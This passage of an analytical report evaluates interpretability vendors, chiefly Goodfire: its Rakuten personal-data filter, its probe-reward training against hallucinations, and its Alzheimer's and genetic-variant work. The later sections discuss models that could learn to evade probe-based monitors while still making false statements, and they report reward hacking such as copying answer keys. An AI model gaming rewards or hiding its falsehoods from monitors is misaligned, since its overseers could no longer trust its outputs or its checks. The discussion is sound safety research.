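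A bank with its own neural network could quickly run most of the missing tests. Its validation team could apply DLBacktrace, LRP and SHAP to the same few hundred applications, change the inputs that each method ranks highest, and see which method best predicts the effect on the model's output. The team could then scramble the model's weights to check that the explanations change, and look for cases where DLBacktrace gives a high score to something that helped the applicant. None of this requires Lexsi's cooperation, which makes DLBacktrace easier to check than most commercial products of its kind.

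The firm also has competition from at least one bank. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias (2025) present a version of LRP that does not depend on a particular type of network, which is also the main selling point of DLBacktrace. They argue that LRP has not spread because programmers had to rewrite it for each new design. Two of the three work at Scotiabank AI Research, part of a large Canadian bank. If their method works as described, a bank could get much of what DLBacktrace offers from a better-known family of methods, subject to any patent, and would have less reason to pay a vendor.

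## Goodfire: detecting personal data for Rakuten and reducing false statements

Goodfire is a San Francisco lab that studies and alters AI models by reading their internal activity, mainly with probes and sparse autoencoders. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024 as a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Ho previously started the recruitment company RippleMatch, where Balsam also worked, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. McGrath had led a research team at Google DeepMind.

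Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. OpenAI later looked into buying it for at least four times that valuation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* dates the talks to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it would be more valuable on its own. OpenAI's interest is better evidence of the quality of Goodfire's work than an investor's valuation, since OpenAI's researchers can judge that work, but OpenAI may have wanted the staff more than the products.

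### Products and customers

Goodfire's first platform, Ember, gave developers access to the features inside a model. The firm removed features linked to harmful content before release, according to Goodfire's *our approach to safety*. Its current product is Silico, a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast page *Thinking in Silico*. Silico has versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision, but none specifically for finance or government.

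Goodfire lists the Arc Institute (a biology research center), Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners. Prima Mente's model led to a claimed discovery about Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire appears to have named no bank, insurer or government agency as a customer, and Mayo Clinic is its clearest example of a customer in a regulated sector. Its best-documented customer project is with Rakuten, which owns a bank and insurers but bought the system for detecting personal data for use with its AI agents.

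On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's staff will help monitor and debug training runs. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps repair a model is badly placed to give the public an independent opinion of that model. Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

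### A filter for personal data

Rakuten runs AI agents that customers write to in Japanese and English. Some messages contain names, addresses, phone numbers or email addresses, and Rakuten wanted to remove these before sending the text to outside model providers. It began working with Goodfire in 2024. The figure in the title of Goodfire's customer page, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, is Rakuten's whole monthly user base in Japan, and far fewer people may use the agents.

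The filter had to be cheap to run, because it would check every message, and it had to miss very little personal data. It also had to be trained on messages written by a language model, to keep customers' real data out of training. Goodfire had no access to the real messages, so it could not know in advance how closely the invented ones resembled them.

Staff of both companies describe the method in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. When a customer writes a message such as "Send it to Yuki Tanaka, 4-12 Nakamachi," a second language model, which Goodfire calls a "sidecar", reads it alongside the main model. The sidecar is Llama 3.1 8B, a free eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. It splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through 32 layers. After layer 12, the sidecar's activity for each token is a list of 4,096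 numbers.

A sparse autoencoder then rewrites those numbers as 32,768 features, nearly all of them zero for any one token. Goodfire had trained this autoencoder on general English and Japanese web text. A classifier then uses the active features to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. It should label "Yuki" and "Tanaka" as parts of a name, and the software can then remove them.

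The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Each feature may have a clear meaning, but nobody could follow how so many trees combine them. Goodfire says its first checks found the features "very interpretable" but doesn't report the results. The published evidence therefore covers how well the filter detects personal data, but doesn't show that anyone can understand why it flagged a particular word.

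### What the accuracy figures compare

The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96%, while the same Llama model reached only 51% when prompted to find the personal data. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, the share of personal data that the filter flags. If a filter flags 100 items, 96 of them correctly, and misses four other items of personal data, its precision, recall and F1 are all 96%.

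Rakuten cared most about recall, because any personal data the filter misses is leaked. An F1 of 96% is consistent with any recall from about 92% to 100%, so a buyer should ask for recall separately, and Goodfire does chart it. Goodfire counts a result as an *exact match* if the filter marked precisely the right tokens, and as a *partial match* if it marked at least half of the item's tokens as some kind of personal data. Neither quite measures leakage, because a filter that removes the street but leaves the house number may score a partial match, while one that removes a harmless extra word fails the exact test even though nothing leaked.

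The comparison with prompting shows that Llama's internal activity contains information that a simple prompt doesn't bring out. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe was trained on labeled examples of the task, while the prompted model had no task-specific training. Some of the 45-point gap probably comes from that training and would have appeared without using the model's internal activity.

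Goodfire also compared the probe's cost with that of larger models used as LLM judges. At comparable accuracy, the probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, though the customer page gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Any of these differences would save a lot of money for a company that checks every message, but few companies would choose an expensive general model for this job if a small specialized one could do it.

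### A smaller model did as well

The researchers trained such a specialized model by fine-tuning DeBERTa, an older language model considerably smaller than Llama, on the same task with synthetic data. It matched the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones, so Rakuten had no reason to prefer the SAE on accuracy alone. This is the most important baseline in the study because it has the same training advantage as the probe and doesn't use the internals of a second model.

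Goodfire publishes this result and says that companies shouldn't use probes in some contexts, but it gives two reasons why they might in others. The first is flexibility. A company that wants a fine-tuned model to look for something new must retrain it, which may make it worse at its old tasks, or run another model beside it. Once a sidecar is running, engineers can add a probe at almost no extra cost without changing the existing ones. The second reason is that SAE features can help staff check whether a probe relies on something meaningful or on an accident of the training data.

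The first argument depends on how many things the customer wants to detect. If the sidecar costs 20 times as much to run as a small fine-tuned model, it is cheaper only when it replaces more than 20 of them, and one DeBERTa model can already detect all four kinds of personal data. A bank with dozens of rules for its chatbot might reach that point, but Goodfire's published cost comparison doesn't include DeBERTa, so the bank would have to calculate this itself. The second argument could matter a lot to a validation team, but it depends on the interpretability results that the firm left out.

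The customer page doesn't mention DeBERTa, and its claim of "best-in-class recall" is hard to reconcile with the partial-match result. A buyer who reads only that page would miss the finding most relevant to the purchase.

Rakuten put the filter into use, and Goodfire calls this the first known enterprise use of SAEs as a guardrail for language models. This is better evidence than a customer logo on a website, because the team tested the filter on real messages and reported that a rival method did equally well. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the messages are private. They could build a similar filter from the published description and test it on public data, but this wouldn't show how many addresses Rakuten's version misses.

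### The dispute over SAE probes

Goodfire's researchers were surprised that the SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes, which take the 4,096 numbers directly as input. Most earlier work had found no such advantage. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with other methods on more than a hundred classification tasks, including hard cases with few examples, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual data sets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement.

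Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. It trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on kinds of request absent from their training data. Ordinary probes did very well, while SAE probes did worse on the new kinds, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. By December it had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems and measuring progress by experiment. It explained this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

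At Rakuten, the SAE probes lost much less accuracy than ordinary probes when the team moved from invented messages to real ones. The best ordinary probe used a different kind of decision-tree model, which could have explained part of the gap, so the team also tested an ordinary probe with a random forest. The SAE probe still performed better.

Goodfire offers several explanations for the difference from earlier work. The shift from invented to real messages may have been larger than in other studies. Its SAE had eight features for each dimension of the layer, while most earlier ones had 32, and a larger set may split one concept into fragments that generalize poorly. The Rakuten probes also label single tokens, while earlier ones classified whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English alone, the SAE probes did not beat the ordinary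 ones, so an English-speaking bank should not expect the same gain.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has objected to reading too much into tests of this kind. Caution is reasonable because labeled data suits an ordinary probe, which only has to find whatever separates the two labels, whereas an SAE might reveal something nobody thought to label. A lender that doesn't know what is wrong with its model can't train a probe to detect the fault, but it could examine the SAE features that are active when the model rejects applicants. This is a weak defense of using SAEs for the Rakuten filter, because Rakuten knew exactly what it wanted to find.

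Goodfire no longer accepts the simplest account of SAEs, which treats a model as a collection of separate concepts, each with its own strength. Balsam told Cognitive Revolution that related concepts instead share a space whose shape carries meaning, so the days of the week form a small space inside a larger one for calendar time. An SAE that lists "Monday" and "Tuesday" as unrelated features would miss that structure.

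In October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that AI models only look tangled because researchers have misread them. In an early image model, for example, a neuron that responded to both cars and cats turned out to respond to a V shape that both contain. Newsroom America, in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), reports an enthusiastic reception and several objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. If Hilton is even roughly right, customers should judge Goodfire's tools by their results on the customer's own task, because nobody can yet explain a model as a whole.

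### Using probes to train a model

A probe can also help train a model. Goodfire calls its research program for this "intentional design", and its first published example tries to reduce *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models present as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards. All seven authors work at Goodfire. They used Gemma 3 12B, a free model from Google.

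Reinforcement learning has a model produce many answers, scores each one, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Checking the facts in a biography requires searching for sources, which costs too much to do millions of times. Goodfire did this checking once, trained probes to predict the results, then used the probes to score answers.

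The researchers first had Gemma write four long answers to each of about 21,000 factual questions. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out about 65 claims per answer and checked each one twice by web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, with the rest undecided.

The team then trained two probes on Gemma's internal activity. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates whether the claim is false. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini had marked out.

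When that probe flags a claim, the software prompts Gemma to keep, correct or retract it. Before training, Gemma kept 39% of more than a million false claims, tried to correct 48% and retracted 13%. Only about 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, though 69% of its retractions were right.

Two more probes score the repairs, one for corrections and one for retractions. The software multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for readability and one for staying on topic. A fluent repair therefore can't earn more than its probe score. The researchers also steered the model toward three corrections for every two retractions, because it might otherwise have defaulted to retractions, which are easier. They trained it for 360 steps.

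Once trained, the model can write 32 versions of each repair. The software picks the more common action among them, correcting or retracting, and uses the version with the highest probe score. It can insert the repair into the answer for the model to continue from, or save it for later.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini to score the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. They say they spent about $3,818 on scoring with probes, roughly 90 times less, but that excludes the cost of the five million claims Gemini had already checked. Goodfire's blog post on the same work, *Features as Rewards*, gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole training run. That is less than the paper's figure for scoring alone, which covers most of the run but not all of it. The saving would be large on either figure, but a customer would want to know which is right.

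### What "58% less likely to hallucinate" means

The main claim is that the method makes the model 58% less likely to hallucinate. Most of this reduction comes from the correction harness, software that finds doubtful claims and inserts repairs while the model writes. The table shows what happens to every 100 false claims that the original Gemma would have made.

| What happens to the claims | Number out of 100 | Where the effect comes from |
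|---|---|---|
| The trained model does not make them | 10 | Training alone |
| They do not appear because of repairs inserted earlier in the answer | 35 | Mostly the harness |
| A repair corrects or retracts them, after subtracting new errors | 13 | Harness and training together |
| They remain | 42 | |

A customer who used the trained model without the harness would get a 10% reduction. The 35 claims in the second row disappear because a model that has read a correction makes fewer mistakes afterward, partly because it doesn't build on the first error. Goodfire notes that the original Gemma gets a 24.9% reduction from this effect without the new training. Its total reduction with the harness is about 31%.

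Training and the choice among 32 repairs therefore account for about 27 of the 58 points. This is a real gain, and larger than the 10% in the first row suggests, because the trained model also writes better repairs. The short versions of the claim are less careful. The paper's abstract mentions the harness in brackets, but the funding announcement says that Goodfire "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training", which training alone did not do.

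The repairs can also leave the false statement in the text. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the model writes that Babe Ruth won 12 World Series, breaks off with "actually, let me check that", and says that the right number is seven. Goodfire counts that error as resolved. This may be fine in a chat, but a hospital would not want a false diagnosis followed by a retraction in a patient's notes, so it would need a further step to delete the false sentence.

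The harness also misses many errors. Of 100 false claims that the trained model still makes, the probes flag 56. The model properly corrects about 12 of these, retracts 20 and mishandles the other 24. About 15% of the flags fall on claims that are not false, so the model may retract something true.

### Who graded the test

Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels used to train the probes and also graded the final test. Suppose it marks a real but obscure court case as false because a web search doesn't find it. The probes would learn to flag such cases, the trained model would learn to retract them, and Gemini would count each retraction as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the same prompts and tools, which makes most labels "internally consistent by construction". They also checked labels by hand, which helps, but checks by human fact-checkers from outside the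 firm would be much stronger evidence.

The researchers held out 999 questions from training, about 250 each on biography, medicine, law and citations. Tests on these subjects are useful to a hospital or a law firm, but the training data covered all four, and its questions came from the same collection and asked for the same kind of long, fact-filled answer. The test therefore shows that the method works on new questions similar to those used in training, but not that it would work on other kinds of text, such as a bank's letters.

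The trained model probably did not reduce its errors just by saying less, since it made 63.4 claims per answer without the harness, against 63.6 for the original. With repairs inserted, the number fell to 59.1. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers and chose the trained model's in 50.9% of them, so its style seems no worse. In rare cases, repeated repairs made the rest of an answer incoherent.

Goodfire claims "no degradation on standard benchmarks" in its blog post. Most scores hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The tests were also insensitive. The original Gemma scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in Goodfire's setup, while Google had reported 83.8 for the same model. If the setup failed to measure most of the model's mathematical ability, it could also have missed some damage to that ability.

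The researchers compared their probes with Gemma's written grades of its own repairs. Using the probes to choose among 256 repairs produced nearly 15 percentage points more successes, so Gemma's internal activity again contained more information than its written answers. But the main results don't include a small text model trained on the same Gemini labels, the kind of baseline that did so well at Rakuten. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the benefit came from looking inside the model and how much from millions of labeled examples.

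An outsider could check parts of this, because Goodfire has published full answers with their grades and Gemma is free to download. A hospital's staff could check 200 of the medical claims against their own references and see how often Gemini was right. This would take a few days and test the weakest part of the evidence.

### Can a monitor survive being used for training?

Many safety researchers object to training a model on a signal from its own internal activity. Suppose a bank uses a probe to detect false statements and rewards the model whenever the probe detects none. The model could improve its score by telling the truth, but it could also keep making false statements while its internal activity changes so that the probe no longer detects them, leaving the bank with a dishonest model that its monitor doesn't flag. Prasad and colleagues cite Bailey and colleagues (2024), who showed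 that a model's internal activity can be altered to evade such monitors.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Balsam and McGrath take the worry seriously, agreeing that "paranoia is a way of life" in alignment research. Their main precaution is to compute the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training generates a repair, the software feeds that text to the frozen copy, and the probe measures the copy's activity. This blocks the most direct way to cheat, because changes inside the model in training can affect the score only if they change the text.

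Running the probes on a frozen copy does not block every way of fooling them. The model might learn phrases that make the frozen copy's activity resemble its response to a true statement, such as a confident tone or a precise date. The extra scores for readability and relevance rule out gibberish but would not stop a plausible falsehood. After training, the researchers tested whether the probes still worked by using them to choose repairs and having Gemini grade the results. The success rate was essentially the same whether the probes ran on the original model or the trained one. If the model had learned to fool the probes, they should have chosen worse repairs.

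This is encouraging, but it comes from one 360-step training run of a mid-sized model, with Gemini as the grader. Prasad and colleagues say that more training might change the result. The probes that detect false claims also faced an easier test than those that score repairs, because the team never used the detection probes as rewards. They kept working, which shows that a monitor can stay useful when a model is trained on something else, but that isn't enough to answer the objection.

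*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a worse result from a simulated robot controlled by a model called Octo. Some of Octo's SAE features seemed to be associated with success, so the researchers had the software generate several possible movements and pick the one with the best feature score. The scores rose, but the robot completed the task in only one of four trials, no better than when movements were picked at random. Without this selection step, Octo succeeded in all four.

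The experiment shows that a signal can correlate with success and still be a bad target. But four trials are very few, and the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show that a model will learn to fool a probe. The difference from Goodfire's result may lie in the labels. Goodfire trained its probes on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, while the link between Octo's features and success came from a small pilot. A buyer should ask what outcome the vendor's signal is based on, and whether the vendor checked that outcome again after optimizing for the signal.

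Goodfire has since built probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by a shortcut such as copying the answer key. This behavior appeared in 50% to 96% of test runs across three free models and three benchmarks, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The probes found cases that LLM judges missed when reading the models' written reasoning. Goodfire suggests using the probes to pause training runs and repair faulty tasks, without making them part of the reward. It is also studying how to stop models from learning to cheat. If it uses these probes as rewards for that purpose, it will need a check that played no part in the training to tell whether the cheating has stopped.

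## Goodfire and Prima Mente: a medical finding drawn from a model

Prima Mente develops blood tests and treatments for brain disease. Unlike Rakuten, it already had a detector, a model called Pleiades that estimates from a blood sample whether someone has Alzheimer's disease. Its scientists did not know what in the blood the model was responding to. They had thousands of possible signals to follow up and limited laboratory time, and they hoped to move toward approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, Goodfire supplied its Ember platform and research scientists who joined Prima Mente's team. The explanation Prima Mente received was that Pleiades detects the disease largely from the lengths of DNA fragments.

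### From a blood sample to eleven numbers

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it circulates in short fragments, most commonly about 167 base pairs (letters of DNA) long. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* gives the usual explanation, which is that DNA is wound around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 letters wrap around each core, a linking protein holds about 20 more, and the spool shields this stretch from the enzymes that cut up the rest. The fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical tags that help control which genes are active. Methylation patterns differ between cell types, so they can show whether a fragment came from, say, a brain cell or an immune cell.

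Pleiades has seven billion parameters. In *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues (2025) say they trained it on a proprietary set of 1.9 trillion tokens, each standing for a DNA letter or a methyl group. For a diagnosis, the software keeps only DNA fragments from regions where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of numbers, and a second network combines these lists into a summary of each region, then combines the region summaries into a summary of the patient. Prima Mente trained this second network on 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

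Goodfire's research post *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team analyzed this system. The researchers first trained probes on Pleiades' numerical representations of single fragments. The probes accurately predicted a fragment's methylation and length but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from. Since a probe can't show which information the model uses, the researchers also trained an SAE on the same layer. They then used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a feature gets slightly stronger, to estimate each feature's effect on the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

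They also found that Pleiades arranges fragment lengths along a smooth U-shaped curve, and they looked for lengths that the model treats specially. The post reports the result inconsistently, saying first that the curve bends least near 167 letters and later that the bending peaks at 147 and 167.

In the last step, the team built a much simpler classifier that does not use Pleiades. For each of 354 DNA regions, they calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, which gave 2,478 candidates. They converted each person's measurements to ranks, so a region counts as having short fragments only relative to that person's other regions. They then drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the candidates that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of them. They combined the eleven that remained using logistic regression, which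 turns a weighted sum into a probability.

A doctor could see which of the 11 numbers raised a patient's score, which nobody can do with Pleiades. But choosing 11 measures from 2,478 using data from only 81 people is risky. Even if fragment length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's, about 124 of the candidates would, on average, pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance. Resampling does not reliably remove these because every resample comes from the same 81 people, so the classifier has to be tested on other people.

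### What 25 people can show

Goodfire tested it on 25 people from OPTIMA, another Oxford study, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection procedure to methylation and to cell-type measures, which estimate how much of the DNA comes from each kind of cell.

| Signals used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
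| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier, on Parkinson's disease data | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The intervals are wide because, with only 25 people, each person has a large effect on the AUROC. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of those pairs correctly. Each patient appears in 13 pairs, so if one patient's score dropped from the highest to the lowest, the AUROC would fall by 0.08.

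A 95% interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. For fragment length, it runs from barely better than chance to excellent. For methylation, it runs from worse than chance to 0.79, just above the score for fragment length. So even if methylation were as good a signal as fragment length, there would still be a fair chance of getting these results.

Two methods' intervals can overlap even when one method is better, particularly when both were tested on the same people. A better comparison would resample the 25 people many times and compute the difference between the two methods each time, but Goodfire doesn't report one. A rough estimate that treats the two methods' errors as unrelated gives an interval for the difference of about −0.09 to 0.55, so fragment length may be far better than methylation or slightly worse. The gain from 0.78 to 0.84 when the signals are combined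 is even less certain. The best score is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of six classifiers' scores on the same 25 people.

Other researchers have found a methylation signal. *Circulating neuron-derived cfDNA for blood-based detection of Alzheimer’s and other neurodegenerative conditions* (2026) reports that DNA with the methylation pattern of neurons was more common in the blood of 35 Alzheimer's patients than in that of healthy people. But across all the diseases studied, the patients averaged about eight years older than the healthy group, so age may explain part of the difference. Goodfire's main group was better matched for age.

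Goodfire suggests that the classifier's failure on Parkinson's data shows potential for telling the two diseases apart. It may, but a classifier that had only learned a quirk of the Oxford samples would also score about 0.5 on Parkinson's patients. Conditions other than Parkinson's matter too. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that fragment lengths differ in people who have had a stroke, and strokes are common among older people with memory problems.

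### A finding about a model or about a disease

On its life sciences sales page, *Uncharted discoveries, unlocked from the models you built*, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, and says it was validated on an independent cohort. On its customer page, though, Goodfire writes "if validated", and in its research post it calls the work an "early proof-of-concept". Goodfire also warns there that the sample is small and comes from one place, and that fragment length may reflect how the blood was collected rather than the disease. The post is the fairest of the three descriptions, but a hospital buyer may well see only the sales page.

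The sales claim conflates three questions: whether the model relies on fragment length, whether fragment length is associated with Alzheimer's, and whether a test based on it would help patients.

The best-supported claim is that the model relies on fragment length. The nine features support it, as does the simple classifier, which performs nearly as well as the full system. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* reports an AUROC of 0.82 for the full system. But two classifiers can score alike while using different information. A stronger test would be to shorten the input fragments without changing their methylation and see whether the diagnosis changes. Another would be to switch off the nine features. Goodfire says it switched off the main signals to study weaker ones, but the post gives no figures. Outsiders would need Prima Mente's classifier and the patients' DNA data to run these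 tests, and neither appears to be public.

There is much less evidence that fragment length tracks the disease. Settling this would take hundreds of people from several places, with everyone's blood handled the same way, and then laboratory work on why the fragments change. *The ctDNA Paradigm*, a 2026 review of DNA tests for cancer, notes that incomplete separation of plasma from blood cells can alter fragmentation patterns. *Decoding Glioblastoma Through Liquid Biopsy* reports that repeated freezing and thawing degrades fragments shorter than 150 letters. Goodfire's selection procedure favored the share of fragments shorter than the nucleosome core, which is about 147 letters. If the patients' samples had been thawed more often than the others, the classifier might have been detecting that difference rather than the disease. Converting measurements to ranks removes changes that affect all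 regions equally, but not changes that affect some regions more than others. The OPTIMA result makes it less likely that the finding is a quirk of one collection, but a sample of 25 people is too small to rule that out.

In January 2026 Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way, and on its customer page it promised a publication. Neither company appears to have published the results by December 2026. Prima Mente does have a paper, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, at ICML 2026, a leading peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. The paper's abstract covers DNA from blood but reports no Alzheimer's result, whereas the abstract of the 2025 preprint claimed high accuracy.

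Few outsiders have commented on the study, and their comments are mostly favorable. Decoding Bio praised it as a way to get testable ideas out of opaque models but did not mention the width of the intervals. The trade magazine GEN repeated the claim about fragment length and reported an 89% "success rate" for Pleiades without saying what counts as a success. GEN also called brain biopsy the current diagnostic standard, although doctors normally confirm Alzheimer's in living patients with a PET scan or a lumbar puncture.

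The signal may also be less new than the phrase "novel class of biomarkers" suggests. Goodfire notes that cancer researchers already use fragment length, but says nobody had systematically applied it to Alzheimer's. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* (Stancheva, Toncheva and Karachanak-Yankova, 2025) cites an earlier study that found differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. A scientist who knew the cancer research could have thought to try fragment length without examining a model's internals. Goodfire's comparison of three kinds of signal would then have ranked it first.

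Goodfire says interpretability helps with "hypothesis triage", or deciding which of many possible signals scientists should test first. This seems a reasonable use of the method, and Goodfire's researchers say the model changed their priorities. But one promising case can't show that the method works better than expert judgment, which would require testing a number of hypotheses from each source and comparing how many hold up.

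There is no evidence yet that the test would help patients. It would have to improve on existing blood tests, which measure proteins linked to Alzheimer's. The FDA cleared one of these, PrecivityAD2, in August 2026 for people as young as 40 with cognitive symptoms (Thompson, 2026, *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40*). Goodfire's study doesn't compare the fragment classifier with such a test on the same people. Even accurate tests can be misused, and experts warn that the approved ones are not for everyone (Park, 2026, *Who Should Get a Blood Test for Alzheimer's Disease?*).

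The British ADAPT trial is an example of how to test whether a diagnostic tool benefits patients. According to EMJ's *NHS Clinics Launch Alzheimer’s Blood Test Trial*, researchers are recruiting 1,100 people with memory symptoms or mild dementia and giving them a protein blood test. Half get their results within three months and the rest after 12 months, so the researchers can see whether early results speed up diagnosis, change care or improve quality of life.

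Prima Mente is sponsoring its own study, SANDBOX, with a planned enrollment of 1,000 patients. MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025) says Imperial College London leads the study, but the chief investigator, Ivan Koychev, is also Prima Mente's head of clinical translation. According to MediWales and the Health Research Authority's official summary, *Project SANDBOX*, the study combines a protein test, epigenetic markers (such as methylation), genetic testing, online memory tests and AI. A good result for the combination would not show that fragment length contributed to it. Progress also looks uneven, since NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page gives September 2026 as the start date for its Edinburgh site but lists the site as still in setup.

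### Predictions for 4.2 million genetic variants

Goodfire's project with Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, is much easier for outsiders to check. It concerns genetic variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, often by a single letter. ClinVar, a public database, lists millions of variants and records which ones laboratories consider harmless or disease-causing. About 2 million are still of uncertain significance, so the family of a child with a rare illness may get a test result that doesn't show whether a variant caused it.

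Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes the tool, EVEE. EVEE runs the normal and altered sequences through Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many species. A probe uses the difference in the model's internal activity to estimate whether the variant causes disease. Other probes estimate what the variant disrupts, such as a site where the cell splices genetic messages. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes an explanation from those estimates.

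Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. The preprint, *EVEE* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), gives the same score on 833,000. The probe also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data.

Such high scores depend partly on which variants are in the test. Variants that cut a protein short are easy to classify because they are usually harmful. A probe can also do well by recognizing the gene, since the share of harmful variants differs greatly between genes. To guard against this, Goodfire tested MAPS, a related tool for proteins, on proteins unlike those in its training data. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, a recheck posted by the Goodfire researcher ching-goodfire, reports that score for missense variants, which swap one protein building block for another. The figures for EVEE and MAPS are not directly comparable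 because the models and the tests differ.

The recheck also includes an earlier benchmark covering 60 genes, on which two established tools, AlphaMissense and REVEL, beat all of the newly trained probes, including those built on Evo 2. The researcher concludes that "competitive" is more defensible than "better". This is in tension with the EVEE preprint's claim to outperform existing tools, though again the tests differ.

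The recheck also found a problem with sample size. The 12,565 variants in the test come from only 581 proteins, and a probe tends to do well or badly on a whole protein at once, so the test has far fewer independent cases than variants. When the researcher resampled groups of related proteins instead of single variants, the intervals became more than twice as wide. Other medical data sets can have the same problem.

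EVEE's explanations have weaker support than its predictions. An LLM judge gave them 3.8 out of 5 on 154 well-documented variants, compared with 2.8 for explanations written without the information from Evo 2. The baseline is sensible, but grades from geneticists would be more convincing. The test also left out the variants for which explanations matter most, those that nobody yet understands. Goodfire says the explanations are hypotheses that need expert review.

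A readable explanation may also have little to do with why a prediction is right. In an earlier experiment with a protein model, the named disruptions alone separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of at most 0.669, while a plain score from the same family of models reached 0.873. The MAPS recheck calls the list of disruptions a readable description and "not the thing that makes the prediction accurate". EVEE has the same design, in which one probe makes the prediction and others provide the material for the explanation. A convincing explanation is therefore not a reason for a doctor to trust the prediction more.

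The public data let outsiders check the predictions directly. The *EVEE* (2026) download covers 4,252,870 variants and lists EVEE's scores next to ClinVar's labels and the scores of rival tools, so researchers can recompute the AUROC for a single gene or type of variant. They can also run a stricter test as laboratories classify more of the uncertain variants, by comparing the new labels with the scores in the April 2026 file, which Goodfire can no longer adjust, provided they exclude any labels decided with EVEE's help.

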